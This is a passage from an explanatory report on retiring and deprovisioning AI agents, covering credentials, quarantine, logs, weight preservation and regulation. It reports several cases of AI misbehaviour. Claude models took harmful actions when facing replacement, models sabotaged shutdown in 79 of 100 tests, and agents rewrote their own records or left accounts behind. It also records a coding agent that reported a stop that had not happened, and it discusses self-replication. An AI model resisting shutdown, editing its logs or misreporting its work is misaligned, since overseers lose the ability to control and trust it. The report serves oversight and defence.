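| 5. Finish or cancel open tasks | Customers don't get refunds they were promised | More tasks arrive after staff have finished the list |
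| 6. Revoke credentials | A leftover process can still read customer records | A refund fails between approval and payment |
| 7. Remove schedules and subagents | Jobs with their own credentials keep running | Staff lose track of the work those jobs still had to do |
| 8. Settle memory and logs | Personal data stays in storage with nobody responsible for it | Investigators lose evidence |
| 9. Deprovision the identity | Someone can issue new credentials to the old identity | Staff can no longer look up what the agent had access to |
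| 10. Verify | Nobody notices that an earlier step failed | The check misses actions still waiting in a queue |

The order changes in an emergency. If the agent is leaking customer data, the company should block it and revoke its credentials immediately, then repair any half-finished tasks.

### Announcing the date and stopping new work

The retirement announcement should give the last day of service, the replacement and the name of someone who can grant exceptions. It will reach employees but not the programs that call the agent, so the owner also has to search the logs for automated calls. Thirteen months of logs would cover a job that runs only once a year, such as the finance department's year-end close.

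On the last day of service, the company closes every route for new work, including the chat window, the support mailbox and calls from other agents. Tasks already under way can continue. If the agent usually finishes a task within two days, few will remain after a week.

Some users may not be able to switch in time. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through private law, suggests narrowing an agent's scope instead of revoking its authority if a complete stop would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on remedies and notice periods in advance. For example, the help desk agent could lose the tool that pays refunds but keep reading order records for another month.

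### Quarantine

During quarantine, the company blocks the agent from running but keeps its configuration and records. If a department that missed the announcement complains, an administrator can lift the block.

A longer quarantine reveals more forgotten dependents. If a program calls the agent once every *T* days, and a quarantine of *q* days starts at a random point in that cycle, the chance of a call during the quarantine is *q*/*T*, up to a maximum of 1. A 30-day quarantine will catch a weekly job, but has only a 33% chance of catching a quarterly one and an 8% chance of catching a yearly one, so quarantine cannot replace the search of old logs.

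A block may also cover less than administrators expect. Microsoft says that blocking an agent made with Agent Builder or Copilot Studio affects it in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in other Microsoft products, such as Outlook and Teams. Blocking an agent made with SharePoint or Foundry affects it only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, so programs that call a Foundry agent at its own address may still reach it.

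The model provider's records can show whether the block worked. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by API key and model. If an agent has its own key, any usage of that key during quarantine means something is still running.

Quarantine preserves the agent's configuration but not its model. For instance, Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A company that quarantines an agent using this model has until that date to restore the agent unchanged, or to rerun it while investigating a complaint.

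### Finishing or cancelling open tasks

Once the agent is in quarantine, staff finish or cancel its unfinished work. Their list of that work should include promises the agent has made to customers as well as tasks in its queue.

Cancelling a task does not always stop it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a failure that could affect the help desk agent as follows:

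1. At 16:58, the agent sends a refund to the payment company's queue.
2. At 17:00, an administrator cancels the task and gets a confirmation. She also revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended.
3. At 17:05, the payment company pays the refund, because its queue accepted the request before the cancellation.

The administrator's three checks correctly showed that the task system had accepted the cancellation, the token no longer worked, and the process had stopped. But none of them covered work that another company had already accepted. Zhu and Wang point out that cancellation in both MCP and A2A is a request and does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

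The proposed remedy is a "fence" at the system that carries out the action. From a recorded moment, the payment system rejects any request that depends on the agent's old authority. It also reports which requests it accepted before then, so that staff can account for every refund.

Zhu and Wang tested the idea on 17 simulated cases with no real outside provider. A scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped issuing new authority. The system rejected the action in two runs that added a fence, and in two others that tested a restart and an outdated process. The results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often real payment systems would need it.

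When a company retires an agent, it may not be able to stop everything that agent used. Suppose the help desk agent being retired shares a translation agent with the sales department. Shutting down the translation agent would interrupt the sales team's work, but leaving it alone could let it keep using the help desk's permissions. Zhu and Wang propose switching the translation agent to the sales department's authority in a single step, but only if that authority is sufficient by itself.

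In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls in software frameworks for building agents. According to Zhu and Wang, the problems included tasks that kept running after they were cancelled or reached a time limit, and work that ran a second time. Khan also concludes that the final check on an action should happen outside the agent's own software.

### Revoking credentials

Once the tasks are settled, the company revokes the agent's credentials. If the agent shares a database key with four others, the company must first give those four their own keys. It should also disconnect any tool that runs on the maker's personal credentials, because revoking the agent's token will not affect those credentials.

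Credentials that the agent passed to subagents are harder to cancel. Some token designs let the holder create a token with fewer permissions for a subagent without contacting the system that issued the original. This is fast, but the issuer then has no list of the tokens it needs to cancel. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes revocation in such chains as largely unsolved. One partial solution is the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a standard that systems can use to notify one another of revocations in near real time.

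*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking one credential should invalidate every credential derived from it. Other companies' systems would enforce this, so the agent would not need to cooperate, but each system could reject a credential only after receiving notice of the revocation.

South therefore recommends limiting how many actions a credential allows, as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a subagent makes ten requests a second and its token stays valid for another hour. It could make 36,000 requests before the token expires. A token limited to 50 requests would stop working after the 50th, however late the revocation arrived.

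### Schedules, subagents and tests of stopping functions

Next, the company removes the agent's scheduled jobs and subagents, since those with their own credentials can keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a signal to stop the parent agent also reach its subagents.

Stopping an agent can also trigger another process. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Staff should look for such triggers before they shut the agent down. The paper, which deals with agents under test, also recommends protecting shutdown controls and records so that agents cannot change them.

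Agents' own stopping functions are not always reliable. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, all using the model GPT-6.1 Sol. They ran the stopping test five times per agent, starting each run in a fresh container (a sealed-off software environment) with no internet access. They judged the results by inspecting the container, including its list of running processes, rather than relying on the agents' reports.

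| Agent | Controls | Result in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Can stop a task by its identifier | It reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running |
| Codex CLI | Can stop a task through its terminal session | It stopped the right task |
| Gemini CLI | Can list background processes but not stop them | The identifier it gave belonged to a wrapper program, not to the process doing the work |

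Five runs are too few to establish how often a function fails. Even when all five give the same result, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57%. The researchers also tested only specific product versions, without the usual interactive interface. An agent on a hosted platform has different controls, and the experiment does not show that those controls would fail too.

Closing a session may not remove its scheduled tasks either. In another test, a scheduled task was still present when the researchers resumed a Claude Code session, although the task did not run in the non-interactive mode they used. Staff should therefore delete schedules in the system that runs them and check for leftover processes in the operating system.

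A leftover process can be dangerous even without credentials of its own. In all three products, a process could read secrets such as API keys from the settings of another process running under the same user account. If the company starts the replacement agent under the old agent's account, a leftover process could read the new agent's keys.

### Memory, logs and deletion

Administrators can delete an agent made with Agent Builder from the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Microsoft then removes the agent from its inventory and deletes all associated files and the storage container that held them. The change can take up to 24 hours to reach all users. During that time, they may still see the agent in their lists but cannot use it.

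The delay is a minor inconvenience, but Microsoft also warns that the deletion is irreversible. Suppose a company deletes an agent in February, and in March a customer complains that the agent wrongly refused a refund in January. If the only copy of the returns policy the agent used was among the deleted files, the company can no longer check what that policy said.

Keeping all of a retired agent's records can conflict with data protection law, because its conversations may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limit how long companies may keep personal data and often give people a right to have it erased. The company can reduce this conflict by treating each kind of record separately.

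| Record | What the company could do with it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, versions, approvals and test results | Keep them in the registry after removing any personal data |
| List of the agent's actions, such as refunds | Keep it for as long as customers can dispute them, with customer numbers instead of names |
| Conversations and memory | Delete them on a fixed date, except those needed for an open complaint or investigation |
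| Keys and passwords | Revoke them and leave them out of the archive |

Customer numbers still count as personal data if the company can link them to people, so the list of actions needs a deletion date too.

Before an administrator deletes an Agent Builder agent, someone has to save the necessary records. If the owner has left, an administrator can first assign the agent to a new owner, who gets access to any files the previous owner uploaded.

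Deleting an agent's memory may leave other copies of the same data. Li and colleagues found that text from a deleted note remained in the session record. In all 15 runs, web content that agents had fetched also stayed in these records after the task. To erase one customer's address, a company may therefore have to search the agent's memory, session records and backups.

An agent's session records can be poor evidence because the agent may be able to change them. With permission checks off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own records. Logs from a customer database or payment system are more reliable if the agent had no permission to edit them.

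### Why revocation is not deprovisioning

Revocation cancels an agent's current authority, whereas deprovisioning permanently removes its identity and all its access rights. South warns that if a company only revokes an agent's credentials, other systems may still have the agent registered and trust it. For example, the customer database may still list the help desk agent as a permitted user. If an administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's account, then issues a new credential to that identity, the agent regains its old access.

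To deprovision the agent, the company deletes its identity in the central identity system, which then signals every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists. Companies already do this for departing employees through a standard called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). South describes a draft extension to SCIM that would give agents their own type of record, but it was still experimental in October 2025. Without the extension, staff may have to remove the agent from some systems by hand.

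Many revocations have nothing to do with retirement. Surapani and colleagues list a leaked credential, a changed prompt, a removed tool and an unusual pattern of calls among the possible reasons. If the company deleted the agent's identity each time, it would have to set the agent up again after every false alarm.

They therefore recommend four separate states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The help desk agent is registered once the company has recorded its owner, tools and limits, and active once it can obtain credentials. If it starts making strange requests, the company suspends it and can reactivate it after an investigation. The company never reactivates a retired agent but keeps its record, so an auditor can still find out which agent paid a particular refund.

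The company can meet South's aim of permanently removing an agent's identity and still keep a record of it if it deletes the account and every access right but keeps the agent's identifier and history in a separate archive. It should never give the same identifier to another agent, because both agents' log entries would then appear to belong to one agent.

### Checking that nothing still runs

Staff should make the final check without relying on the agent or its own list of tasks. They can call the agent's old address, look for its processes, and search the logs of the database and payment system for requests under its identity. They should repeat the log search after the longest interval between its scheduled jobs has passed, because an earlier search would miss a monthly job that has not yet run.

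Zhu and Wang's method has three possible results: the evidence shows that the old authority can no longer cause any action, the evidence shows that something is still active, or the result is unknown. If the payment company doesn't confirm that its queue is clear, the result remains unknown, however long staff have waited. The company retiring the agent should then keep the retirement open instead of treating the lack of confirmation as success.

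Even after a successful check, a shared subagent may still be working for another department. Shutting down the agent also does not reverse payments it has already made.

### AWS's guidance and the missing evidence

AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* deals mainly with choosing which agents to retire. An agent moves through four stages: active, under review, deprecated and decommissioned. The company records each agent's owner and purpose, tracks when someone last called it, and flags inactive agents for their owners to review. Every quarter, teams go through the full inventory, merge agents that do the same work and retire those nobody needs.

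AWS also tells owners to check for seasonal agents before retiring anything. One of its examples, a disaster recovery agent, is an especially difficult case because it may go unused for years and still be essential.

The guidance does not explain how to shut an agent down, including how to revoke credentials, finish open tasks, stop subagents or decide what to do with memory and logs. A company could use AWS's stages to choose which agents to retire and the ten steps above to retire them.

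AWS claims that decommissioning saves computing resources and gives attackers fewer ways to get in. Both effects are plausible, but AWS cites no study that measures them. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Zhu and Wang tested individual mechanisms, so they do not show whether a full retirement process reduces incidents.

A company can measure whether its retirements work by searching its logs for requests that used retired agents' identities or keys. If it retires 40 agents and finds no such requests 90 days later, that is encouraging, but with only 40 agents the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Any requests it finds would show which step failed.

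### What the owner cannot retire

These steps cover only what the company controls, not copies that other people have imported or rebuilt. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that shutting down an agent under test can likewise stop only activity the evaluator still controls.

Revoking the original agent's credential still cuts off any copy that uses it to reach the company's systems. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, other companies would refuse such a copy too. Neither measure affects a copy that needs no credential.

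For these copies, the company has to rely on other people. It can use lineage records to find the people who took them, tell those people whether it retired the agent for safety reasons, and ask stores to remove republished versions.

A developer can stop offering and supporting an open model, but the weights people have already downloaded stay on their computers and keep working without the developer's servers. Developers therefore have to settle any doubts about a model's safety before they release its weights.

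### Preserving retired models

AI developers can choose to keep a retired model's weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models. The full wording, quoted in Häggström's *On model weight preservation*, also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it does not cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed.

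Anthropic gives several reasons for its promise to preserve the weights of retired models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can no longer compare it with newer ones after it is retired. In safety tests, some Claude models were motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic also considers that retirement might affect the models' own welfare. Preserving the weights makes retirement less final, which might weaken a model's motive to resist it, but the promise alone is not evidence that it does.

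The company also committed to interviewing models about their own retirement, as Anthropic noted in its 2026 update on Claude Opus 3.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the commitments as going further than any he had seen from other AI companies, but argued that Anthropic still needed to find practical ways to preserve some access to old models. Cost is the main obstacle. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models. It hopes to make past models available again someday, but has given no date.

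Storing a model's weights carries much less risk than leaving an agent active. The weights are files that can do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers, and they include no scheduled jobs or access to a customer's database. The main danger is theft, so the developer has to protect the archive. By contrast, a forgotten help desk agent can still read customer records whenever somebody calls it.

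Bringing an agent back takes more than the model's weights. Anthropic's archive does not contain the instructions, tools and memory that a customer added, and the customer cannot use the archived model unless Anthropic makes it available again. A company that may later have to explain its agent's decisions therefore needs to save the agent's configuration and, before the provider retires the model, finish any tests that require it.

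## Laws, standards and official guidance

Few laws deal with AI agents directly, but a company that carelessly changes, shares or retires one may still break the law. The most detailed relevant law is the European Union's AI Act, which also covers companies outside the EU that supply AI systems there. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets credit. An ordinary help desk agent is not high-risk, but a copy of it can become high-risk if someone uses it for a task like these.

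Several governments have published guidance specifically on agents. On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which extends its technical standard for federal agencies. In May, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent standards, and a research centre at UC Berkeley has adapted NIST's general AI risk framework for agents.

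According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, most of which would otherwise have started in August.

| Source | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, importers, distributors and deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
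| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models | 2 August 2025 |
| European Commission's guidelines on those models | Nobody, but they show how the Commission reads the Act | July 2025 |
| Australian addendum | Federal agencies that adopt the technical standard | 4 June 2026 |
| Six-agency guidance | Nobody | May 2026 |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May |
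| NIST's work on agents | Nobody; NIST's standards are voluntary for private companies | Began in early 2026 |
| Berkeley profile | Nobody | 2026 |

Organisations in Singapore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether or not they follow the country's voluntary framework, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

### When a change makes someone the provider

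Under the AI Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it or has it developed, then supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and assess it against the Act's requirements before release. A deployer, which uses the system at work, has fewer duties.

Article 25 turns somebody else into the provider in three situations:

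1. They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. They make a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The size of the edit is not part of the definition.

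| What an employer does | Does the employer become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Resells the recruitment agent under its own brand | Yes, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently |
| Corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions | No, because compliance and purpose stay the same |
| Removes the step in which a recruiter reviews each rejection | Probably, because this weakens human oversight |
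| Switches to a newer model that the seller covered in its assessment | No, because the seller planned the change |
| Switches to a model that the seller never assessed | Yes, if the change affects compliance, for instance by making the agent less accurate |
| Copies its own help desk agent and tells the copy to rank job applicants | Yes, if it was not the provider already, because the new purpose is high-risk |

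One new sentence in the instructions is enough to cause the last case. The employee who writes it may not know that the company must now carry out a full assessment, even though the help desk agent was approved earlier.

Once another company takes over as provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that specific system. It must still give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This division suits a sale between two known companies, but it is less useful when an agent passes through several anonymous parties, because the new provider may not know whom to ask for the documents.

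The definition of a substantial modification is harder to apply to an agent's accumulated memory. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could describe what the agent may remember and how this may affect its answers. If the memory then changes the agent in a way the description does not cover, the exemption no longer applies, but no single edit shows when that happened.

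The Act also exempts any high-risk agent that a private company already has in service when the duties begin, until the agent's design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing all their agents at once, but it gives them a reason to avoid redesigning an old agent, even if a redesign would make it safer.

### Why edits to an agent never reach the compute threshold

The rules above concern complete systems. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the GPT and Claude models that agents run on. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies one of these models becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

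A common estimate of training compute, in basic calculations, is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where a token is a short piece of text. Suppose the help desk agent runs on an open model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

| What the company does | Training compute | Share of the threshold |
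|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the instructions 1,000 times | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 20 tools | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tunes the model three times over on 50,000 support tickets of 1,000 tokens each | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |

Editing an agent's instructions and tools does not train the model, so it does not count towards the threshold. Running the edited agent uses computing power, roughly 2 calculations per parameter per token, but this is not training either. Even if it counted, an agent that handled 2,000 requests a day at 5,000 tokens each would need about 4,100 years to reach the threshold.

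Fine-tuning counts, but the company in this example would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach one third of the compute used to train the original. Companies that fine-tune a closed model usually don't know how much compute the original took. When they don't know, the Commission instead uses one third of 10²⁵ calculations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ if it does not. The fine-tuning on support tickets is about 500 times too small to reach even the lower threshold.

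One objection to the Commission's approach is that compute is a poor measure of danger. In *RefusalGuard*, a small amount of training on school mathematics made two models substantially less safe. The approach is still defensible, because many of the duties of model providers concern documentation and copyright, and imposing them on every company that fine-tunes a model would do little for safety. The test for high-risk systems is better suited to catching dangerous changes, since it is based on the effect of a change rather than the compute used. However, an agent that is not high-risk falls under neither test, even if fine-tuning has weakened its refusals.

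The guidance on agents partly fills this gap with recommendations that apply to changes of any size. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which events trigger a review and to sort changes into categories, because a change to one agent can affect others connected to it. In one of its case studies, the PwC Singapore team that built a report-writing agent also monitors the underlying model for changes and manages the updates so that users don't have to.

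The six agencies recommend keeping versions that a team can roll back to, and restricting agents to approved versions of approved tools. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Like the hash of a manifest, this proof might not reveal a change to the provider's model.

The most useful provision for copies is in the technical standard from Australia's DTA, which covers reusing AI assets and applying them to new or changed uses. An agency that adopts it therefore has to consider the standard again when it gives an existing agent a new job, even if nobody has edited the agent.

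### Correcting, withdrawing and recalling an agent

Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to act immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have, by getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them.

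This invented case applies these duties to an agent with untracked copies. A company sells a recruitment agent to 40 employers. The employers' staff make another 60 copies for subsidiaries and departments, and outsiders rebuild five more from leaked instructions. The company then discovers that the agent marks down applicants who have taken parental leave.

The seller can inform every employer of the 40 original agents. If it hosts them itself, it can also disable all 40 at once, so the duty works well for the originals.

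The seller has no list of the 60 internal copies and depends on the employers to pass on its warning. If an employer has substantially modified a copy, the employer is now its provider and has to correct it. If the copy is unchanged, the seller is probably still the provider, but it cannot disable a copy it does not know about. If the employers can find half of the copies, the other 30 keep running.

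The seller has no duty to act on the five rebuilt agents, because it did not put them on the market. Each stranger who supplies one or puts it into use is a provider, but may not know about the fault.

Even if the seller and the employers do everything they can, 35 of the 105 agents keep their fault. In the earlier repair model, this is a *cs* of about 0.67. The Act sets no minimum for the share of copies that a provider must be able to find. It requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release, which may reveal some copies but is not the same as keeping a list of them.

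Two other duties cover some of the remaining agents. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system poses a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. Therefore, if a manager at a subsidiary reads about the fault in the news, the subsidiary must stop its copy without waiting for the seller. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system within a maximum of 15 working days. The company must deal with every affected system it has supplied in the EU, but the authority first has to identify the company.

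The EU's public database of high-risk AI systems will include each system's status, such as whether the provider has recalled it. An employer could check that status regularly if its records show which system each copy came from.

None of these recall duties applies to the ordinary help desk agent. If the agent leaks customer records, data protection law may require the company to act, but the AI Act does not require the company to recall its copies.

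The voluntary guidance relies more on controlling access than on finding copies. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents, regular checks of the registry against the agents that are running, and a rule that systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. IMDA recommends that an agent's permissions be non-transferable by default and last only for a set time or session. A copy would then have to obtain its own permissions, which would give the company a chance to notice it.

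Like any registration rule, these measures would cut off the 30 forgotten copies only if those copies needed the employers' databases, and would not affect the five rebuilt agents.

The six agencies also describe a weakness that can defeat such a block. In one of their scenarios, a support agent's permissions are checked only when it starts, and it relies on the stored result afterwards. An attacker who has taken over one of its components can then reach account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. For the same reason, an agent may keep its access after a withdrawal until somebody restarts it. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request.

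### What the guidance requires at retirement

The Australian addendum separates monitoring from retirement. Its statement AGT.8 covers monitoring and reads "Undertake ongoing monitoring for individual agents and agentic systems." DTA divides it into two criteria:

- AGT.8.1, which agencies must meet: "Continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with its environment."
- AGT.8.2, which agencies should meet: "Establish a control tower to provide system oversight."

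A control tower is a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with the rules. It may also show their versions and health. AGT.8 could therefore help an agency notice a forgotten agent, but does not require the agency to shut it down.

That duty is in Criterion 147, which predates the addendum and requires agencies to securely decommission or repurpose a system's computing resources. DTA adds three actions for agents: shutting down each agent's processes, decommissioning its data or memory, and removing or repurposing the tools, logs and other resources that only that agent used.

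The DTA standard's *Statement 40* requires agencies to define what they are shutting down, analyse the effects on their operations and tell everyone affected. *Statement 41* requires them to keep compliance records, including those they create during the retirement. An agency that deleted an agent's logs under Criterion 147 could break this rule, so it should first move the logs it needs to keep into its permanent records.

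The main omission in Criterion 147 is credentials. DTA lists "lingering access" among the dangers of poor decommissioning, but the three added actions do not mention keys, tokens or accounts. The criterion also does not mention copies or scheduled jobs, although the jobs might count as agent resources.

The six agencies' guidance has sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but none on retiring them. However, some of its advice on credentials and records would cover what Criterion 147 omits.

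| Question | Australia | Six agencies | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent? | A person whom the agency makes accountable for its decisions | Whoever the organisation's policies name as legally accountable and as owner of the risk | The supervising agent, user or department linked to its identity |
| How does anyone know what is running? | A control tower | A registry, compared regularly with live agents | A central system that issues and tracks identities |
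| What ends its access? | Shutting down its processes and removing its tools | Credentials that expire when the job is done | Removing identities that nobody needs any more |
| What happens to its records? | The agency keeps compliance records and removes or repurposes the agent's own logs | A person reviews any request to delete logs | Logs record its actions and decisions |

Singapore's advice on identities comes closest to covering deprovisioning. IMDA presents central management of identities as a way to prevent agent sprawl, which it lists among the risks of using many agents. Australia's DTA is more explicit about memory, recommending that agencies set rules for how long an agent keeps information and how the agency disposes of it. Those rules would settle many questions before retirement begins. Combining Australia's shutdown plan, the six agencies' expiring credentials and Singapore's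 removal of old identities would cover more of the work of retiring an agent than following any single document.

The word "must" in the Australian documents is less binding than it looks. An agency has to satisfy the required criteria to meet the technical standard, but ACS (2025), Australia's professional association for technology workers, reports that government policy only "strongly recommends" adopting the standard. The policy itself is mandatory for non-corporate departments and agencies (those not legally separate from the government), according to Australian Government Architecture's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*. DTA says that agencies using agents "are expected to apply" the addendum, but names no penalty for those that don't.

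The mandatory policy may do more than the addendum to expose forgotten agents. ACS reports that agencies must review high-risk uses of AI every year. Such a review could reveal that nobody uses an agent any more, but only if the agency had listed the agent and classified it as high-risk.

The AI Act has no general retirement procedure, but it regulates the records of high-risk systems. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after they put a system on the market or into service, and both providers and deployers must normally keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The ten-year period can therefore end soon after a system is retired. If a company puts a high-risk agent into service in 2028 and retires it in 2037, it may delete the documentation in 2038, when complaints about the agent's last decisions could still be open.

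In January 2026 NIST asked for public comments on agent security, and Mallah's proposals for limits on subagents were one response. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative and proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation. These steps set no requirements, so they give companies no procedure for retiring agents. The identity project could still help with retirement, because shared standards would make it easier to remove an agent's access to many systems at once.

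### The Berkeley profile and its critic

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, is a 55-page extension of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It covers agents that resist being stopped or spread to other machines, which ordinary retirement procedures don't account for. The profile lists self-replication among the risks of agents and treats agents as untrusted, because tests have shown that they can undermine oversight.

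Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a critical post, describes its main controls:

- Limits on permissions, so that an agent has only the access its role requires, with autonomy graded from L0 to L5.
- Checkpoints at which a person steps in, for example after a set time without supervision, after a certain number of calls to other systems, or when the agent asks for something outside its scope.
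- Automatic emergency shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, with manual shutdown as a last resort.
- Safeguards that prevent an agent from getting around a shutdown.

Permissions are the most important control against self-copying because they can block an agent's access to its model's weights and to other machines. An automatic shutdown might stop an attempt in progress, but not a replica already running elsewhere.

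The Stanford critic argues that these controls depend on conditions that an agent may undermine. The critic first objects to checkpoints based on a limit on the number of calls. An agent can search, fetch data and delegate work within one cycle, so it may already have made the important decisions before it reaches the limit. The critic would instead require approval before each sensitive action.

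This is good advice for actions such as paying a refund, but the argument behind it goes too far. The critic claims that agents do not work in separate steps at which a checkpoint could interrupt them, yet an approval gate also has to interrupt the agent at a particular step. The surrounding code passes on each tool call and can hold it back, so both an approval gate and the profile's checkpoint for requests outside an agent's scope could stop an action before it happens.

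The critic notes that the profile itself cites evidence of models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests. As with self-copying, an agent may do this only because it helps with its task. The profile recommends safeguards against this, but the critic says it does not explain how they would withstand an agent that works against them. The post does not identify the models or the test conditions, so the figure shows that sabotage is possible but does not measure how often a workplace agent would attempt it.

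The critic's best point is that the profile treats shutdown as ending a single agent, although subagents can keep running after their parent is shut down. Agents at OpenAI left administrator accounts behind in July 2026, which supports this concern. The critic proposes adding controls on messages between agents, limits on spending and speed, and a procedure for quarantine and rollback.

These proposals come from the critic's own catalogue of 48 controls, which the post promotes without any test showing that they work better. An approval gate or kill switch from the catalogue would fail just as one from the profile would if the agent could edit its settings.

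The Berkeley centre does not appear to have published a reply. Defenders of the profile could point out that it already calls for safeguards against circumvention, and that a general framework cannot specify the engineering for every product. This answers the criticism that the profile ignores the problem, but not the criticism that it gives companies no method.

The government guidance recommends putting controls where the agent cannot change them. The six agencies recommend that no agent be able to modify its own privileges or write to the logs. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to written instructions. DTA advises government agencies to set minimum technical requirements for kill switches. A company can test these controls before deployment by telling an agent to prevent its own shutdown and checking, from outside the agent, whether it succeeds.

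### Duties that fall to nobody

The rules work best when a known company supplies a known system to known customers. Several tasks fall outside that pattern.

**Recording copies.** None of the duties above requires a person who copies an agent to tell the original's owner, or requires the owner to keep a list of copies. The AI Act's duty to inform deployers therefore covers fewer people as copying becomes easier.

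**Warning people outside the supply chain.** If the help desk agent's maker finds a dangerous flaw in its instructions, the AI Act does not require anyone to warn strangers who have reused them. A store that kept download records to send such warnings could protect users' privacy by recording only an account identifier and using it only for safety notices.

A skill or a set of instructions is probably not an AI system by itself, so its author is probably not a provider under the EU AI Act. The Act does require companies that supply components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give. But it exempts those who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. Many public skills would be exempt. This protects volunteers from legal work they could not afford, but it also leaves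 each user responsible for repairing a widely copied skill.

**Taking over an ownerless agent.** Australia's addendum requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions. The requirement does not cover who takes over if that person leaves, so the agency has to choose a successor under its own rules.

A copy whose maker is unknown combines these problems. Suppose an anonymous account publishes an altered version of the recruitment agent, and an employer in Spain starts using it. The anonymous person is legally the provider and has to assess, correct and recall the agent, but the authorities may have nobody to contact. They can order the employer to stop using the agent and, if the store counts as a distributor, order the store to stop supplying it. Neither order applies to other employers who have already downloaded the agent.

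If the altered agent only answers customers' questions, it is not high-risk, and the AI Act gives nobody a duty to recall it. The employer is then the only party that knows the copy is running and can switch it off. The employer should therefore refuse agents with no identifiable maker for any work that involves personal data or money. If it uses one anyway, it should take on the maker's tasks as well as the owner's, including testing the agent, watching for reported flaws and arranging its retirement.
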